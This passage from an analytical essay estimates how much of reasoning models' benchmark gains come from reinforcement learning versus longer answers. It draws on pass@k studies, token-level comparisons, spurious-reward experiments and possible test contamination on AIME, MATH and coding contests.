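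Ord's split relies on one pair of models and on a guess about how they are related. If Anthropic also improved Sonnet 3.7 in other ways, RL's share at equal length is even smaller. The straight line also fits poorly near the bottom of the scale, where the older model's AIME score lies. S-shaped fits make the gap at equal length larger, but still much smaller than the gain from longer answers.

RL was responsible for more than 4 of the 49 points on the mock AIME, because it taught Sonnet 3.7 to make good use of 30 times as many tokens, which the older model could not have done. The split between RL and longer answers matters because developers pay for RL once, but for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

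### Raising the limit on answer length

During R1-Zero's training run, DeepSeek raised the limit on each answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The AIME score then jumped and finished about 7 points above its earlier trend. Doubling the length of every answer would add 9 points if the score rose at the rate o1's does with test-time compute. Most of R1-Zero's answers were well below the old limit, so the higher limit probably helped mainly on the hardest problems.

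Khatri and colleagues ran a controlled test of the limit by training with ScaleRL at 14,000 and 32,000 tokens. With the higher limit, the model improved more slowly at first (a lower B in the log-sigmoid law) but had a higher ceiling (a higher A), and it eventually overtook the other run on held-out problems and separate tests. A lower B widens the climb, while a higher A makes a fixed score easier to reach, so the width between two human anchors could increase or decrease. If the upper anchor lies between the two ceilings, only the run with the higher limit can reach it, so raising the limit changes the width from infinite to finite.

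Longer answers aren't always better. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several methods of controlling length on more than one base model. In both mathematics and code generation, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. Meta's Muse Spark also learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens during part of its training. A fair comparison at a fixed length therefore has to use a length that suits the model, because a model forced to write too much could look worse than it is.

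### What a width at fixed answer length would be

Suppose the score rises by p points for each tenfold increase in training steps at a fixed answer length, and by t points for each tenfold increase in answer length. With length growing as n^k and compute as n^(k+1), as before, the slope against RL compute is

b = (p + k × t) / (k + 1)

Solving for p gives

p = (k + 1) × b − k × t

When answer length is fixed, every step uses the same compute, so p is also the points gained per tenfold increase in RL compute. The width at fixed length is then the height of the human band, 53 points, divided by p. The table uses o1's two slopes, b = 16.5 and t = 30. OpenAI hasn't published how fast o1's answers lengthened, so each row assumes a different k.

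| Growth in answer length | k | Share of the gain due to length | Points per tenfold at fixed length | Width of the human band at fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 16.5 | 3.2 |
| As in the Qwen3-14B runs | 0.4 | 52% | 11.1 | 4.8 |
| As in R1-Zero's run | 0.7 | 75% | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| In proportion to steps | 1 | 91% | 3.0 | 18 |

If answer length is held fixed, the band could be anywhere from slightly over 3 orders of magnitude wide to so wide that RL would never cross it in practice. The 91% in the last row is close to the 92% Ord found on the mock AIME, though the two figures are for different companies' models.

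The calculation assumes that a half-trained model gains as much from longer answers as the finished o1 does. It probably gains less, because models learn to use long answers well during RL. If so, t is too high and the widths in the lower rows are too large. R1-Zero gained about 37 points per tenfold increase in steps. Applying the same t to it leaves 16 points at fixed length and a width of 3.3, compared with the 2.6 measured on its actual compute.

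Measuring this directly would require several checkpoints from one RL run, each tested at the same set of answer lengths. Plotting the scores at any one length against RL compute would then show the width of the curve. Ord notes that people inside the leading companies could easily do this analysis, while outsiders have to compare released models that differ in more than their RL. No one seems to have published such a measurement for AIME.

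The closest study varies model size instead of RL compute. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. They used simple tasks with adjustable difficulty, such as adding a list of numbers. Doubling a model's size let it handle lists about 1.6 times as long, but larger models did not systematically use fewer tokens on a task of a given size. Applying the same design to checkpoints from an RL run would show how much of the improvement remains when answers are the same length.

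### Problems the base model could already solve

In a single attempt, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time looks almost the same as a model that never solves it. Pass@k can tell them apart. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Given many attempts, a base model should therefore catch up with its RL-trained version if RL only makes rare successes more common, but should stay behind if RL teaches the model to solve new problems.

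In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They gave each base model and its RL-trained version the same prompt and up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem. The RL models were ahead with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, another mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. Two models with stronger RL, including the one from *DAPO*, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME but eventually fell behind.

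The lists of solved problems are further evidence that RL mostly draws on abilities the base model already had. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, a model trained by RL on code solved 20, including 19 that its starting model had also solved.

Lucky guesses are a serious concern on AIME, which has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model could occasionally answer without any working. That left 18 of the 30, and the curves still crossed. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, compared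 with four of six for the RL model. The base models also caught up in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

In another experiment, the team followed one model during RL on 2,000 competition problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
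| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 rose throughout training while pass@256 slowly fell, so the model became more reliable on a slightly smaller set of problems. On held-out problems, pass@1 after 150 steps had closed only a quarter of the gap to the base model's pass@256. Six RL algorithms had nearly the same result at that point, which suggests that a better update rule alone would not close the gap quickly.

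These runs were small, however. The model made about 460,000 attempts over the 450 steps, a twelfth as many as R1-Zero made, and went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. This repetition may explain why accuracy kept improving on the training problems but almost stopped improving on the held-out ones. It could also have narrowed the range of solutions the model tried.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions outscored its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces can therefore add solutions that the base model rarely or never finds, which is another reason to count the compute that went into those traces.

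### When training widens the range of solvable problems

Longer training may produce a different result. ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 GPU-hours. To keep the run stable, the team limited how far the model could drift from a reference copy and periodically reset that copy. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. ProRL also used different tasks and methods from Yue and colleagues' runs, so length alone may not explain the different result.

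Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes with a single base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained two models from it with RL, one on mathematics only and the other on mathematics and code, and made 1,024 attempts at each problem with each of the three models. CodeContests is a set of programming problems, and BoxNet is a reasoning task at which the base model rarely succeeds.

| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
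|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | 15.7% | 51.4% | 90.0% |
| | RL on mathematics | 33.5% | 67.2% | 83.3% |
| | RL on mathematics and code | 44.4% | 71.1% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 12.0% | 33.2% | 76.7% |
| | RL on mathematics | 24.0% | 51.2% | 83.3% |
| | RL on mathematics and code | 31.2% | 58.4% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests | Base | 19.7% | 42.7% | 63.1% |
| | RL on mathematics | 25.8% | 46.3% | 63.7% |
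| | RL on mathematics and code | 31.6% | 48.4% | 60.5% |
| BoxNet | Base | 3.8% | 17.9% | 34.0% |
| | RL on mathematics | 9.9% | 28.7% | 51.0% |
| | RL on mathematics and code | 11.2% | 30.3% | 67.0% |

On BoxNet, RL clearly widened the range of problems the model could solve in 1,024 attempts. The AIME results are much less certain. After RL on mathematics, the model could no longer solve two of the 2024 problems but could solve two more of the 2025 problems. Three of these four changes each depend on one to three correct answers out of 1,024. The fourth change, a gain, is more convincing because the base model never solved the problem and the RL model solved it 24 times.

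RL can also remove an ability that the base model showed fairly often. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, while the model trained with RL on mathematics and code never did. Over the whole test, the RL model failed 22 problems that the base model had solved, and solved 12 that the base model had not.

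Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort solutions by their main idea, comparing 16 answers from the base model with 16 from the mathematics-only RL model on each of 240 questions. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.2 for the base model to 2.7 for the RL model. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the RL answers used a faster binary search.

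Sixteen answers are too few to show that an approach is new. If the base model uses an approach 5% of the time, 16 answers will miss it in 44% of cases. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of RL, that coverage can rise or fall when training only changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. The outcome at k attempts depends mostly on problems with a success rate of around 1/k. Pass@k rises if RL makes the right strategy more common on those problems and falls if RL makes it less common. A change in pass@1024 in either direction therefore doesn't prove whether a model learned something new.

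### RL as a choice between likely tokens

Akgül and colleagues looked for the same effect at the level of single tokens. They compared four RL-trained models with their base models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. As the base model answered MATH problems, they checked which token the RL-trained version would have chosen at each position. The choices differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, concentrated where the base model was least certain. At those positions, the RL model's choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens, and on average it ranked about second.

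The team then let the base model write but substituted the RL model's token wherever the two disagreed. This was bound to reproduce the RL model's accuracy exactly, because both models always took their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement made the base model write the RL model's answer. In the more informative controls, random substitutions gave no improvement, but using the RL model's tokens wherever the base model was uncertain, whether or not the models disagreed, recovered all of the gain for one pair of models and much of it for the others.

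Small changes at a few positions can still add up to a solution that the base model would almost never write. In a 1,000-token answer, 2% is 20 tokens. If the base model gave each preferred token a 30% chance, it would choose all 20 in about one attempt in 30 billion. Its true success rate is higher because it can reach the right answer in other ways. These experiments used only MATH problems, so they provide little evidence about the top of the human range.

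### How to divide the credit

If RL mainly selects among abilities the base model already has, the base model's pass@k indicates how far RL can take it. Qwen3-14B-Base solved 32% of the 2024 AIME in 4 attempts and 90% in 1,024. By interpolation, its score crosses the human band between about 4 and 740 attempts, a range of 2.2 orders of magnitude. On this view, pretraining had already supplied everything the model needed to reach the upper anchor on that exam. On the 2025 exam, the base model reached only 77% in 1,024 attempts, so RL that only selected among solutions found within that many attempts would fall short of the anchor.

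By the same figures, one attempt by the mathematics-only model matched 4 to 5 attempts by the base model on both exams, and one attempt by the mixed model matched 10 to 12. This gain from selection in the RL runs is modest compared with the hundreds of attempts the base model needs to reach olympiad level.

But the human anchors are single-attempt scores. A contestant who wrote down 740 answers to a problem without knowing which one was right would not get the point. Pass@k scoring would count the problem as solved, as if someone else had picked out the correct answer. Even if RL adds no new solutions, it makes the model give the right one first, so the crossing from student to olympiad level still depends on RL compute. Pretraining makes that crossing possible, and Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest that it also affects how much RL compute the crossing takes.

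If RL can also add abilities, as ProRL's results suggest, the base model's pass@k is not a firm limit, and a long enough run could reach an upper anchor that the base model would miss in any realistic number of attempts. The training curve could then rise past the base model's coverage, whereas it should level off near or below that coverage if RL only selects among abilities the base model already had. Testing this would require the base model's pass@k on the same problems as the training curve, which neither OpenAI's charts nor DeepSeek's curve for R1-Zero includes.

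### Problems the model may have seen before

A base model can also do well when given many attempts because its pretraining data contained the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown the first 60% of each MATH problem's text, reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.8% of the time. On a test published after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model completed none of the problems exactly.

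RL can improve scores on such a test without teaching any mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained the same Qwen model with rewards assigned at random, and its MATH score rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points and rewarding correct ones by 29.1. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the 21-point gain must come from behaviour the model already had. One candidate is its habit of working through problems in code, which became more common during training. Llama and OLMo models mostly failed to improve under the same rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that only correct rewards gave consistent gains on newly generated arithmetic problems.

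On a contaminated test, a training curve rises too fast because a little RL is enough to bring out answers the model has partly memorized. This makes the estimated width too small. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, nearly three quarters of the apparent gain from RL would have appeared with a meaningless reward. Removing test problems from the fine-tuning data, as Khatri and colleagues did for AIME and MATH, can't undo contamination from pretraining.

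In Cheng and colleagues' results, the straight-line width of the human band was 1.9 orders of magnitude larger on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 exam for the mathematics run, and 2.5 larger for the mixed run. Harder questions probably don't explain the difference, since the median human score rose between the two years. Contamination could explain it, but so could a different mix of topics. Google's Gemma 3, trained on the same mathematics problems, gained more on the 2025 exam (4.4 points) than on the 2024 one (2.5 points). Contamination can't be ruled out for the 2025 exam either, because Alibaba released Qwen3 about two months after it.

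High scores carry over to new problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero's largest model scored 36.0% on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its base model, Qwen2.5, was released. That score is above the lower anchor, though 12 points below the model's score on the 2024 exam. The 2025 and 2026 IMO problems were also new to the systems, so memorization can't explain why models now reach olympiad level.

The widths have had much less testing of this kind. R1-Zero's width of 2.2 to 3.0 comes from an exam held ten months before DeepSeek released the base model, and OpenAI hasn't published the training data behind its AIME curves. Only the programming estimate uses contests held after the models' training data ended. That estimate is one to three orders of magnitude, and it depends on two Codeforces ratings, one for o1 and one for o3. If contamination has affected the AIME curves, crossing the human band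 on new problems takes more RL compute than the curves show.
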